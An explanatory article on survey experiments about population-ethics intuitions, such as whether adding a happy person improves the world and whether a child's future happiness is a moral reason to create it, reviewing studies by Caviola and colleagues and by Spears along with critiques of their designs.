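# What people think about creating happy lives and helping existing ones: the experimental evidence

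## What is a study of creating lives asking people to judge?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. A couple deciding whether to have another child faces such a comparison, as does a government whose climate or road-safety policy will change who is born. Philosophers have argued about these questions since the late 1960s, and for most of that time they relied on their own sense of what ordinary people believe. In the 2010s, economists and psychologists began to ask them directly, mostly through online questionnaires.

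In a simple example, a world has only four people. Each person has a score for the happiness of their whole life. A score of 0 means a life neither good nor bad for the person living it, a positive score means a life worth living, and a negative score means a life in which suffering predominates. Three of the people are at 6 and the fourth is at 2. Someone can either raise the fourth person to 6 or create a fifth person whose life will be at 7, but not both. Neither act affects anyone else. The table also gives two other lives the fifth person might have.

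| Option | Happiness levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6, 6, 6, 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Help the fourth person | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Create a fifth person with a very good life | 6, 6, 6, 2, 7 | 27 | 5.4 |
| Create a fifth person with a modestly good life | 6, 6, 6, 2, 3 | 23 | 4.6 |
| Create a fifth person with a miserable life | 6, 6, 6, 2, −7 | 13 | 2.6 |

*Population axiology* by Greaves gives the standard definitions of the two simplest theories. Under totalism, one outcome is better than another if and only if its total well-being is higher. Under averagism, the same holds for average well-being. So a totalist creates the very happy fifth person (a total of 27 against 24), while an averagist helps the fourth (an average of 6 against 5.4). The averagist still prefers creating the very happy person to doing nothing, because it raises the average from 5 to 5.4. But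 adding the modestly good life at 3 lowers the average, so an averagist has to call it a change for the worse, even though the new person has a life worth living and nobody else has lost anything.

People who hold a person-affecting view think instead that an outcome can be better only if it is better *for someone*. Helping the fourth person clearly meets this condition. Creating the fifth meets it only if existing can be better for her than never existing, which many who hold the view deny. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, point out that this denial implies adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. On this view, helping the fourth person is better, because creating the fifth does not improve the world.

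The miserable life at −7 is a problem for this line of thought. If existence cannot be better for the happy person than never existing, it is hard to see how it could be worse for the miserable one, and then there is no person-affecting reason against creating her. Hardly anyone wants to accept that. Most people in the debate want to explain a lopsided pair of judgments, which McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, named the asymmetry. In its strict form, the fact that a life would be bad is a reason not to create it, but the fact that a life would be good is no reason to create it. In the weak form, there is a reason to create a good life, but it is weaker than the reason not to create an equally bad one. Someone who holds the weak asymmetry would welcome the fifth person at 7, but less strongly than they would object to the fifth person at −7.

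Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, describes a weak version that also includes the claim that the reasons to create a good life are much weaker than the reasons to give an equal benefit to somebody already alive. A person could hold one of these two ideas without the other. For example, they could think a new life at 7 is exactly as good as a new life at −7 is bad, and still want to help the living before creating anyone.

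### What philosophers said people believe

The debate began with the objection that utilitarianism, the theory that we should promote happiness, would oblige us to have as many children as possible, so long as they would be happy. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that an increase in happiness counts for a utilitarian only if some particular person becomes happier, and that being born makes nobody happier than they were before. He imagined a king who tells his subjects that their general happiness is about to rise, because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the country. The Martians' arrival raises the average, but no existing subject gains anything from it.

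In 1973 Narveson summed up the idea in a slogan, which Greaves quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". The word "we" turns a claim about ethics into a claim about what people think, and other philosophers repeated the second claim for forty years. McMahan wrote in 1981 that common sense approves the asymmetry, which he defined as the view that a good life provides no moral reason for creating it "or only a relatively weak" one. He would therefore be right whether ordinary people held the strict or the weak form. In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), Broome called neutrality our most common intuition and said that he shared it, though he was arguing that it is mistaken. According to Frick, many people find the asymmetry highly plausible, including some who have opposed it in print.

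Frick supports this with Broome's confession and Broome's observation about road safety. A person saved by a safer road will often go on to have descendants, whose combined well-being is far greater than that person's own. Yet economists who put a value on safer roads almost never count the descendants' well-being. Broome attributes this to neutrality. The omission is some evidence for that, but economists might leave out the descendants only because they are too hard to count.

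Philosophers who relied on introspection did not always reach the same answer. Narveson quotes the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, who in 1961 compared a universe of one million happy beings with one of two million, all equally happy. Smart could not help preferring the larger one, and admitted that he would not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson answered that the size of a population is a matter of taste. The economist Spears (2019) reviewed such claims in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* and noted that nobody had tested the asymmetry empirically. To show why a test would matter, he quoted the philosopher Melinda Roberts, who saw little point in labouring to defend the asymmetry if we do not find it intuitive.

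### Better, a reason, a duty, or first in line

Smart and Narveson were partly addressing different questions. Smart was comparing two universes, while Narveson was mostly concerned with what anyone has a duty to do. A questionnaire can create the same confusion, because a question about the fifth person in the table could mean at least four things.

One question is whether the world with her in it is better than the world without her. This is a value judgment and doesn't require anyone to act. Another is whether her future happiness is a *reason* to create her, perhaps a slight one that many other considerations outweigh. A third is whether anyone has a *duty* to create her. This is a much stronger claim, since it implies that declining would be wrong. A fourth, when resources are scarce, is whether the person at 2 should take priority over the possible person at 7.

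Greaves thinks that if the world with the fifth person is better, there is presumably some moral reason to create that person, but a weak one. She sees several ways a respondent could judge that world better without accepting an obligation to create them. The main one is to deny that we must always bring about the best outcome, as plenty of people do. Caviola and colleagues mention the footbridge case, in which the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push one person into its path. Someone can agree that the outcome with fewer deaths is better and still think it wrong to push.

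Narveson, who coined the slogan, saw value in creating happy lives but denied any duty to do so. Looking back in 2017, in *Population and Having Children Now*, he asked whether the fact that a child would be happy is in itself a reason to have it, and replied "of course!" He also denied that people must give up having children in order to spend the money on those who are suffering now, and left that choice to the parents, provided their children impose no serious burdens on others. A survey that asked him only about duty would have classified him as a believer in neutrality.

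The inference in the opposite direction is just as risky. In an earlier paper, Broome described a couple who stay childless because their own lives will go better that way, although any child of theirs would have had a good life. He wrote that few people would think they act wrongly. He then made a stronger claim, that we think there is "no positive reason at all" for them to have a child. The first claim is very likely true, but the second doesn't follow from it, and a questionnaire can test them separately.

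Whether existing people should take priority is another separate question. McMahan discusses an essay by Gregory Kavka, who held that creating extra happy people has value, but also that we ought not to add to the population if this would leave us less able to do well by those who already exist. Kavka compared the case to promising, where a person who can keep only one promise, and has already made one, should not make another. McMahan objected that the comparison fails once Kavka grants that new people are valuable, since nobody thinks there is similar value in making new promises. Whether or not Kavka's argument works, a survey respondent could hold both of his beliefs.

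A single choice in the four-person world reveals little about the view behind it. Someone who helps the fourth person might hold a person-affecting view, or might just as well be an averagist with no special concern for the living. Even a totalist would help the fourth person if the fifth person's life would be at 3 instead of 7, because total welfare would then be 24 rather than 23. To find out whether people put existing individuals first, a researcher has to make the benefits equal in size and rule out average welfare as the reason for the choice.

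### How researchers put the questions

Two research traditions supply most of the evidence. Spears works in the one that economists call the questionnaire-experimental method. Researchers who use it want to learn what people judge right, not to predict what they will do for money, so they don't pay participants according to their answers. They also ask about realistic stories instead of abstract principles. Spears's asymmetry study describes a couple with two children who are deciding whether to conceive a third. Participants read seven possible facts in random order, including that the child would have an especially happy life, that it would have a life of pain not worth living, that it would be good at sports, and that the couple will soon inherit a fortune. For each fact, they say whether it counts morally for having the child, counts against it, or is irrelevant. Spears was interested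 only in the happy life and the miserable one; he included the other five facts to help people get used to an odd task. His earlier paper, *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017), used the same general method to study choices between populations that differ in size and average well-being.

Moral psychologists are more willing to leave out the story. In one of nine experiments (5,776 participants in total), Caviola and colleagues asked people to imagine a world of a million people, all at exactly 0 on a happiness scale from −100 to +100. They then asked how much better or worse the world would be if one new person joined it, at +100 or at −100. This removes the parents, money and siblings that could sway an answer about a real family, but it asks people to judge a situation nobody has ever been in.

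Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("Much worse") to 7 ("Much better"), with 4 meaning "Equally good". Someone who believes in the strict asymmetry would rate adding a happy person 4 and adding a miserable person below 4. Ratings of 5 and 2 would fit the weak asymmetry, because the rating for the miserable person is two points from the midpoint and the rating for the happy person is only one. Ratings of 6 and 2 would be symmetrical. The researchers also asked about adding a person with a happiness level of exactly 0, which would show any general preference for larger populations.

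The midpoint of the scale is hard to interpret, partly because of a problem Broome had already worked out. Suppose that adding the fifth person at 3 and adding her at 7 are each exactly as good as not adding her. Then adding her at 3 must be as good as adding her at 7, which is absurd, since the same people exist either way and she is better off at 7. Neutrality across a range of good lives therefore has to mean "neither better nor worse" in some looser sense than equality, and no answer on the scale exactly matches that view. A respondent who holds it presumably chooses 4, but so does someone who thinks the two worlds are equally good, and so might someone who finds the question baffling. An average of 4 across a sample is more ambiguous still, because it could come from people who all chose 4 or from people who split evenly between 2 and 6.

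Who sees which question also matters. In a within-person design, each participant judges both the happy life and the miserable one, so a researcher can count how many individuals hold the asymmetry. But participants may notice the pairing and make their answers consistent. In a between-person design, each participant judges only one of the two lives, chosen at random. This removes the temptation to be consistent, but the researcher can then compare only groups and cannot tell whether any one participant holds the asymmetry. Spears used both designs, as did Caviola and colleagues.

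Some work in bioethics also addresses the non-identity problem, which arises when a choice changes *which* person will exist. McMahan gives the example of a woman with a temporary condition that would leave any child she conceives now with a handicap. If she waits, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, so waiting benefits no particular child. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* reports a survey of the public on a real case of this kind, the use of contraception during the Zika epidemic. Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues (2019) followed with another survey in *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*. These surveys bear on priority between possible future children, not between the living and the unborn.

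| Study | What participants judged | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Spears, 2017 | Policies and populations that differ in size and average well-being | Which outcome is better, and which policy to choose |
| Spears, 2019 | Whether a child's future happiness or misery counts for or against having it | Reasons |
| Caviola and colleagues | How many happy people a world needs to be worth having; whether one added person improves it; which of two populations is better | Which outcome is better |
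| *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* | Whether helping a particular future child matters more than changing which child is born | Priority among future people |
| Doolabh and colleagues | The same comparison, applied to public health policy | Priority among future people |

The right-hand column does not include duty, which Spears left out on purpose. He told participants that a fact could count for or against having the child without settling what the couple should do. He argued that nobody could sensibly give a final verdict on a family they knew so little about.

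## Do people think that adding a happy person makes the world better?

On average they do, at least in the two experiments that tested this directly, Studies 2a and 2b by Caviola and colleagues. Participants also thought that adding a miserable person makes the world worse, and by about the same amount, which the researchers had not expected.

In Study 2a, participants first learned that the happiness scale runs from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, and that a person at +1 or −1 feels only slightly better or worse than neutral. The researchers recruited 162 Americans through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 40 cents each. They dropped five who did not accept what the two ends of the scale meant, which left 157.

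These participants then imagined the world of a million people at 0. They judged the neutral newcomer first, then the happy one (a life "full of bliss and joy") and the unhappy one, in random order and on separate pages. Each time, they compared the world containing the newcomer with the world before, answering a question that began "In terms of its overall value, how much better or worse". On a scale where 4 means "Equally good", the happy person scored 5.06 on average, the neutral person 4.23 and the unhappy person 3.08. All three averages differ from 4 by more than chance would plausibly explain.

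At most a minority of participants in this sample held the intuition of neutrality and chose 4. The average answer was 1.06 points above this midpoint, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual answers lie from the average, was 0.99. Together, these figures imply that at least 53% of participants answered above 4, so the high average wasn't due to just a few enthusiasts. (The minimum share is 1.06² divided by the sum of 1.06² and 0.99².)

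That holds for a life of perfect bliss (+100). Someone who is neutral about ordinary good lives might make an exception for such a life, and nobody in Study 2a judged a newcomer at +20.

### The asymmetry that did not appear

Caviola and colleagues had predicted that the unhappy newcomer would change the ratings more than the happy one. In earlier experiments in the same paper, participants wanted clearly more happy people than unhappy people in a world before calling it worth having, so it seemed natural that they would also give more weight to a newcomer's suffering. The researchers were unsure only whether people would endorse the strict asymmetry.

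To compare the two ratings, the researchers reverse-scored the unhappy one by subtracting it from 8, so a 3 (one point below the midpoint) becomes a 5 (one point above it). The average of 3.08 for the unhappy person becomes 4.92, compared with 5.06 for the happy person. The 0.14-point gap is in the opposite direction from the prediction, since adding the happy person moved ratings slightly further from the midpoint. A gap at least that large would occur about 22% of the time even if people weighed the two additions equally, so the researchers treated it as no difference. They described the judgments as symmetrical and roughly in line with classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

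Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real asymmetry. The researchers chose their sample sizes by rough approximation, without a precise power analysis (a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size), and did not preregister either study. For Study 2a, the 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.09 points in favour of the unhappy newcomer mattering more to about 0.37 points in favour of the happy one. If the asymmetry the researchers expected exists on this measure, it is probably small.

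A bigger worry is that the seven-point scale can hide an asymmetry. A respondent might think that one life of torment is twice as bad as one life of bliss is good, but that neither makes much difference to a world of a million people. That respondent would probably tick 5 for adding the happy person and 3 for adding the unhappy one, and the answers would look perfectly symmetrical.

Responses were symmetrical on average, but individuals differed. The statistical test implies that the gap between a participant's two scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, ten times the average gap. Some participants must therefore have cared much more about the unhappy newcomer, and others much more about the happy one. The first group may include people who believe in the asymmetry. The researchers have put their data online, so anyone could count them.

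### An empty world and a full one

Study 2b repeated the test with changes that deal with several of these problems. The researchers recruited 402 Americans through Prolific, another survey platform, and kept 369. Each participant now judged either the happy newcomer or the unhappy one, not both. Half of them considered a world that was empty before the newcomer arrived, and the other half considered one that already held ten billion people, all at 0. The question about a neutral newcomer now came last.

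The researchers also added an answer option for people who thought the question made no sense or did not know what to say. Only seven people chose it, and the researchers excluded them. The option makes midpoint answers somewhat easier to interpret, because participants who were confused by the question no longer had to choose the midpoint.

| World before the newcomer | Happy newcomer (+100) | Neutral newcomer (0) | Unhappy newcomer (−100) |
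|---|---|---|---|
| One million people at 0 (Study 2a) | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Nobody (Study 2b) | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion people at 0 (Study 2b) | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

Respondents again judged that adding a happy person improved the world and adding an unhappy person made it worse, and the researchers again found no significant difference in strength between the two judgments. For the empty world, the two averages were 1.64 and 1.62 points from the midpoint. This partly answers the worry about the coarse scale, because a person added to an empty world is its entire population, so respondents had good reason to use the stronger ratings.

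Study 2b is less precise than 2a, though, because it compares different people. Across the two worlds together, its results are compatible with the unhappy newcomer counting for about a quarter more than the happy one, and for the full world alone they are compatible with a larger asymmetry. The evidence against neutrality is also weakest in the full world, which is the one that most resembles ours. The average of 4.74 and its spread imply that at least about a third of participants there rated the happy newcomer above 4, compared with at least two thirds in the empty world. The true shares may well be higher.

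Participants also slightly favoured adding a neutral person, whose life contains no net happiness, which Caviola and colleagues interpreted as a weak general preference for creating people. Such a preference could hide an asymmetry by raising the rating for adding a happy person and making the rating for adding an unhappy one less negative. When the researchers controlled for the rating of the neutral person, they still found no significant difference.

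That control only adjusts for differences in how much participants like extra people. It doesn't remove the average liking. A more direct approach is to use the neutral newcomer as the baseline for the other two, which gives a different result.

| World before the newcomer | Distance from the midpoint: happy, unhappy | Distance from the neutral newcomer: happy, unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| One million people at 0 | 1.06, 0.92 | 0.83, 1.15 |
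| Nobody | 1.64, 1.62 | 1.39, 1.87 |
| Ten billion people at 0 | 0.74, 0.86 | 0.70, 0.90 |

In all three worlds the unhappy newcomer now counts for roughly a third more than the happy one. We can't tell from the averages alone whether each gap is larger than chance, but all three are in the same direction, across two separate samples. This would fit people giving slightly more weight to suffering than to happiness in a new life, partly offset by a mild liking for there being another person. So people's overall verdicts on the newcomers are symmetrical, but the weights they give to happiness and suffering may not be.

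### Total or average?

The results count against neutrality, but they can't show which rival view people hold. The world of a million people at 0 has a total of 0 and an average of 0. Adding a person at +100 raises the total to 100 and the average to 100 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.0001. Adding a person at −100 lowers both by the same amounts. A totalist and an averagist would therefore agree that the happy newcomer makes the world better, the unhappy one makes it worse, and the neutral one changes nothing. Participants did not quite share that view of the neutral newcomer.

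A researcher could separate the two views only by adding someone whose life is good but below the average, like the fifth person at 3 in the four-person world. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and later experiments in their paper include below-average additions.

Participants rated adding a happy person 0.9 points higher in the empty world than in the full one, and adding an unhappy person lower by nearly as much. A totalist would see no difference between the worlds, because a life at +100 adds the same value wherever it occurs. The researchers suggest that people were responding to average happiness. The first person in an empty world sets the average at 100, while the same person added to a world of ten billion raises it by about a hundred-millionth of a point.

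But if participants had cared *only* about the average, adding a happy person to the full world should have scored barely above 4, and it scored 4.74. Perhaps they cared about both the average and the total. Or they may have been thinking in proportions, as people tend to do with lives. In an experiment that the paper cites, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900. An added person makes up the whole population of a previously empty world but only a tiny fraction of a full one, and someone could respond to that difference without holding any view about averages.

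### Were participants thinking of everyone else?

A new person also affects people who already exist. A happy person is usually good company, and a miserable one may need a lot of help. If participants had these effects in mind, their answers would be little evidence about neutrality, because even someone who holds a person-affecting view can welcome a newcomer who makes existing people better off. Philosophers who discuss these cases with friends often find that the conversation drifts from the new person's own life to the parents and society. Participants in Studies 2a and 2b were told how happy everyone was, but neither study checked whether they had set such side effects aside.

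Caviola replies that the empty world rules them out. Nobody is there to enjoy the happy newcomer's company or look after the unhappy one, but the pattern is the same. He accepts that a different question or framing might have produced different results.

The reply has some force. If side effects on other people mainly explained the ratings, removing everyone who could feel them should have moved the ratings towards 4. Instead, the ratings moved further from it. However, the empty world differs from the full one in other ways too, and some of these could have pushed the ratings away from 4 and hidden the effect of removing bystanders. For example, in the empty world the newcomer alone sets the average happiness and the proportion of people who are happy, and also determines whether there are any people at all.

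People do seem to care about humanity's existence for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to choose between a humanity of one million people at a time lasting 300,000 years and one of a billion at a time lasting 300 years. People preferred the longer-lasting humanity, even though both options contained the same number of lives and the same amount of happiness. A participant with that preference might welcome the first person in an empty world partly because humanity would then exist.

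Study 2b allows a rough check on this. Adding a neutral person to the empty world would also bring humanity into existence, and participants rated that 4.25, against a midpoint of 4. They rated adding a happy person 1.64 points above the midpoint. So the wish for someone to exist seems to account for about a quarter of a point, and the remaining 1.39 points must have something to do with the happiness. Some participants may have pictured a happy founder with happy descendants, which the question did not rule out, but they would still have been valuing new happy lives.

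So people value a new happy life in an empty world, where there are no bystanders to benefit. In the full world, benefits to bystanders might account for part of the 0.74 points, but neither study has a condition that isolates them there.

### Other wordings and other options

The philosopher William MacAskill reported the symmetrical result in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Vinding (2022) objected in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that the result came from one question, and that other parts of the same research pointed towards an asymmetry. Althaus, one of the paper's authors, largely agreed. In a comment on Vinding's essay, he described a pilot study in which 101 participants were given a story about a magical machine that could create a person at the push of a button. On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), creating a happy person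 scored 4.4 and creating an unhappy one scored 1.4. Taken alone, those scores would suggest that the public believes in something close to the strict asymmetry.

Althaus attributed the result to the machine or the button, and said that the effect of wording surprised him more than anything else in the project. A less arbitrary explanation may be that participants in the pilot judged an *act*, and most people think it especially wrong to cause suffering themselves. In Studies 2a and 2b, the new person simply appeared, and participants compared two worlds without having to imagine causing anyone's suffering.

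Two more conditions asked about preventing a person's creation. Preventing an unhappy person scored 5.5, and preventing a happy one scored 3.1, or somewhat bad. The second score counts against neutrality, because if a happy life adds nothing to the world, preventing it should not seem bad. So the asymmetry appears with some wordings and not others, but participants gave the happy life some value each time, though only slight value in the machine story.

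In another pilot by the same team, participants said how many happy people a newly created world would need to make up for ten who suffer. Their answers were far more lopsided than in the main studies. Vinding suggests that people may come closer to judging lives in isolation when the lives belong to a separate new world than when they join ours. If so, people's judgments are more asymmetrical when side effects influence them less. But that pilot also had a button, and it asked participants to accept some people's suffering in exchange for other people's happiness, so it is a poor test of the effect of isolation.

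Bruers (2025) rated the paper highly in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, written for The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research papers. But according to a summary by The Unjournal's David Reinstein, he had only "weak confidence" that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. Studies 2a and 2b always compared two worlds, one with the newcomer and one without, but Bruers expects people's answers to depend on what other options they have, and to change when they see what those answers imply.

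His example is the Repugnant Conclusion, the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for an implication of totalism. For any population of perfectly happy people, a totalist must prefer some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, because enough tiny amounts of happiness add up to a larger total. Agreeing that each extra happy life improves the world is a step towards this conclusion, and someone who has agreed might take it back after seeing where it leads. A simpler case has three options: add nobody, add a person at +20, or add the same person at +100. A participant might call adding the person at +20 an improvement when the only alternative is adding nobody, but object to it when the same person could have been added at +100.

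Bruers did not test any of this, and people might stick to their first answers. But decisions about population rarely involve only two options, so the lack of testing matters. He proposed a survey that adds a third population to the choice and tells participants about such implications before they answer.

The second evaluator, an anonymous economist, questioned whether the studies had enough participants to support the null results and wanted Study 2a repeated around the world. Both samples were American, and the evaluator suspected that how much people favor adding a neutral person might depend on living conditions in their own country. Reinstein searched for later work on the paper's questions and found none.

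## Do people see a child's future happiness as a reason to have the child?

When Spears told participants in words that a couple's next child would be especially happy, nearly four in five counted this as a moral reason to have the child. When he gave the happiness as a number instead, only about half did, even at the top of the scale. Both results suggest that the strict asymmetry is far from universal, but the second is consistent with many more people holding it.

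In the autumn of 2014, Spears presented Americans on MTurk with his story of the couple considering a third child. His seven facts included the child's happy life, the child's miserable life, the father's inherited disease, which will probably kill him in 10 to 20 years, and the parents' life-saving work as doctors, which a baby would interrupt. He asked participants to imagine that the couple somehow knew each fact. In one survey, 232 people said whether each fact was a reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. In another, 186 people rated only the happy and miserable lives, on a nine-point scale from a very strong reason against having the child to a very strong reason in favour. Spears treated any rating other than the midpoint as a sign that the person considered the life relevant.

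| Which life counts morally? | Three-answer survey | Nine-point survey |
|---|---|---|
| Both the happy and the miserable life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the miserable life (the strict asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the happy life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

The results of the two surveys are close, although nobody took both. Spears excluded the 10.1% of participants whose answers he called perverse, such as that a good life counts against having the child. Including them as people who did not count both lives in the expected way lowers the 74% to about 67%, which is still a large majority.

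Spears also wrote that the asymmetry was not statistically more common than the view that neither life matters. That seems too strong, because 57 people across the two surveys gave answers that fit the asymmetry, while 33 said neither life matters. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

Caviola and colleagues called this approach "rather indirect", since Spears didn't ask how good or bad the child's birth would be. Someone who counts both lives might still give misery much more weight. The nine-point ratings offer limited evidence on this. For each participant, Spears subtracted the strength of the reason for having the happy child from the strength of the reason against having the miserable one. The group averages in his graph lie between 0 and 1.2 points, out of a possible 4, so participants did give misery more weight on average. But the 15% who gave happiness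 no weight could account for about half a point of that difference. The averages therefore don't show that a typical participant held the weak asymmetry.

### From three-quarters to a half

In early 2015, Spears ran a different version with 426 people. He used a ladder that economists often use to measure life satisfaction, on which 0 is the worst possible life and 10 the best. To get used to the ladder, participants placed themselves on it, along with the average American, the average very poor person in a developing country, and a financially secure American with a fulfilling career and a healthy family. They then read about the same couple and learned that the child would certainly have a life at a step that Spears picked at random for each participant.

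With each step up the ladder, the share of people who counted the child's quality of life as a reason to have the child rose by 5.4 percentage points, and the share who counted it as a reason against fell by 8.6 points. Even among good lives, support was higher at steps 8 to 10 than at steps 6 and 7. People who strictly believed in the asymmetry would not give more support to the better of two good lives.

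Spears did not discuss how low the support was overall. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, read the percentages off the graphs and found that only about 47% of participants counted even a life at step 10 in favour of having the child. Spears's fitted line ends at about 53%. With around 39 people per step, either figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points. But when Spears repeated the ladder study with 264 new participants in January 2018, Aaron again read a figure of about 47% off the graphs.

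Far fewer people counted happiness in the ladder study than in the 2014 surveys. Spears changed several things at once, so the data can't settle why, but the most likely cause is a small change to one of the answers. In the three-answer survey, participants could say that a fact was "ethically irrelevant". In the ladder study, Spears added that the fact "might matter to the couple for reasons unrelated to morality". Many people presumably think that a child's happiness is an excellent reason to want a child, but would hesitate to call it a *moral* reason. The 2015 wording fitted that view, but in 2014 no answer quite did, and many may have ticked "in favour".

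The description of the life probably mattered too, since "a life of quality 10" is much drier than a life "full of very much joy and well-being". Two other explanations look weaker. One is that participants in the ladder study saw only one life, so they had no miserable child to compare with the happy one. But in the three-answer survey, 76% of people who saw the happy life first still counted it as a reason to have the child. The other explanation is inattention. At the end of the ladder study, 44% of participants could not correctly report both the child's step and that the woman was not yet pregnant, but the fitted line for the remaining 56% ends in the same place.

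The new format also lowered support for the other half of the asymmetry, but by less. On the fitted line, about 75% of participants counted a life at step 0 as a reason against having the child, compared with 87% and 90% in the earlier surveys.

If 75% of people would count the worst life against having the child with the ladder wording, and 47% would count the best life in favour, then between 28% and 53% would show the asymmetric pattern of doing the first but not the second. These limits are rough because the groups are small. Even the lower figure is about twice what Spears found in 2014, and his summary that "few" respondents support the asymmetry depends on the 2014 wording.

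The slopes in the ladder study (5.4 points a step for reasons in favour, 8.6 for reasons against) differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, and in the direction that the weak asymmetry predicts. Spears warned against taking this difference literally, because participants may space the steps of the ladder however they like. The ladder also has no marked zero. If participants think that any life below step 6 is bad, they have six steps of badness to react to and only four of goodness, so they could produce unequal slopes even while weighing happiness and misery equally.

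The 2018 data cast further doubt on the weak asymmetry. Half the participants in that follow-up read the original text, and their slopes were 5.4 points a step for happiness and 7.1 for misery. The other half also read that everyone except the child would be just as well off whether or not the couple had it, and their slopes were nearly symmetrical, at 5.8 and 6.3. With 132 people in each half, the difference could be noise, but it might also mean that part of the extra weight on misery in the 2015 study came from concern about how a miserable child would affect the family.

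### Tricky arithmetic, question order and sex

Spears suspected that the asymmetry is a first reaction that people drop when they think harder. He took the idea from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who distinguishes fast, automatic moral reactions from slow, deliberate reasoning. To measure how much participants deliberate, Spears used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three arithmetic questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

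He also randomised the order of the two lives, reasoning that people who had just counted misery against having a child would be more likely to notice that happiness ought to count as well. In the three-answer survey, 80% of people who saw the miserable life first counted both lives, compared with 68% of people who saw the happy life first. Answers in the nine-point survey were also more asymmetrical when the happy life came first.

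The breakdown of answers in the three-answer survey fits his explanation less well than the headline result does. Seeing the happy life first lowered the share who counted happiness by 5 percentage points and the share who counted misery by 7, though either change could be due to chance. If the order mattered because it prompted people to notice that happiness counts, their answers about happiness should have changed more than their answers about misery.

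The order mainly affected people who did badly on the arithmetic. Among those with no correct answers, seeing the happy life first lowered the share who counted both lives by about 27 percentage points. Among those with three correct answers, the difference was about 2 points. This is some evidence that reflective people have steadier views on the matter, but it doesn't show that they reject the asymmetry more often.

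Spears (2022) wrote in *Reply to Aaron* that participants who got the arithmetic right were more likely to reject the asymmetry. The three-answer survey figures in the *Statistical Supplementary Appendix* to his article don't support this. Among people who saw the miserable life first, each correct answer was associated with a 7-point drop in the share who counted both lives. Among those who saw the happy life first, the score made almost no difference.

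The ladder study gives a better test, because Spears randomly assigned half the participants to do the arithmetic puzzles before the question about the child and half to do them afterwards. Struggling with the puzzles is supposed to make people more reflective. By Aaron's reading of the graph, 56% of those who did the arithmetic first counted a life at step 10 in favour of having the child, against 38% of the others. The order made no such difference to reasons against having the child. Spears had predicted this pattern, but a difference in slopes of that size would arise by chance about 8% of the time, and the evidence from the nine-point survey linking arithmetic scores to the order effect was no stronger.

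Spears took the technique from a 2012 experiment in which Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported that people who did the arithmetic first gave more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat that result. Other methods have not consistently supported the idea that reflection makes people more utilitarian. Time pressure should prevent reflection, but according to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, it has made people less utilitarian in some experiments, more utilitarian in others, and had no effect in still others. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, attributes the impression that the evidence is consistent to selective citation.

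People may reject the asymmetry when they reflect, but Spears's data support this only weakly. Whether they do matters to his larger argument, because he follows Greene in thinking that deliberate reasoning deserves more trust than gut reactions on unfamiliar problems.

Men and women differed more clearly in the three-answer survey, though Spears had not planned to look for this difference. About 84% of men counted both lives, compared with 67% of women, and the asymmetric pattern was more than twice as common among women (17% against 7%). Most of the difference came from answers about the happy life, which 87% of men and 72% of women counted.

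Spears suggests that women may have thought more about the costs of pregnancy and child-rearing, since they bear most of them. He had asked participants to consider each fact separately from such costs, but he accepts that some may not have managed to. He also mentions the politics of abortion. A woman might worry that if she agreed that a child's happiness is a moral reason to have it, she would seem to be agreeing to other things too, although the claim implies nothing about abortion law. If either explanation is right, some participants were answering a broader question than the one they were asked.

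### What else "in favour" might mean

Aaron made a similar complaint about the whole study. He called Spears's article excellent but its design invalid, because participants could have ticked "in favour" without believing that a child's happiness is in itself a reason to create the child. This would overturn the majority in the three-answer survey only if more than a third of those who ticked "in favour" of the happy child did so for some other reason. Aaron didn't estimate how many did.

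One such reason is the joy that a happy child would bring to her family, which the 2014 text did not tell participants to ignore. Spears had partly addressed this in the 2018 follow-up by telling some participants that everyone else would be equally well off either way. This had no detectable effect on their answers. At step 10, participants who read the instruction were if anything slightly more likely to answer "in favour". He adds that the estimated effect is close to zero and not merely imprecise.

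That overstates the precision of a small experiment. The margin of error is wide enough that the instruction could have halved the effect of the child's quality of life on the share answering "in favour". As Aaron points out, Spears also tried the instruction only with the ladder, where support was already lower, so family benefits might explain more of the 74% than of the 47%.

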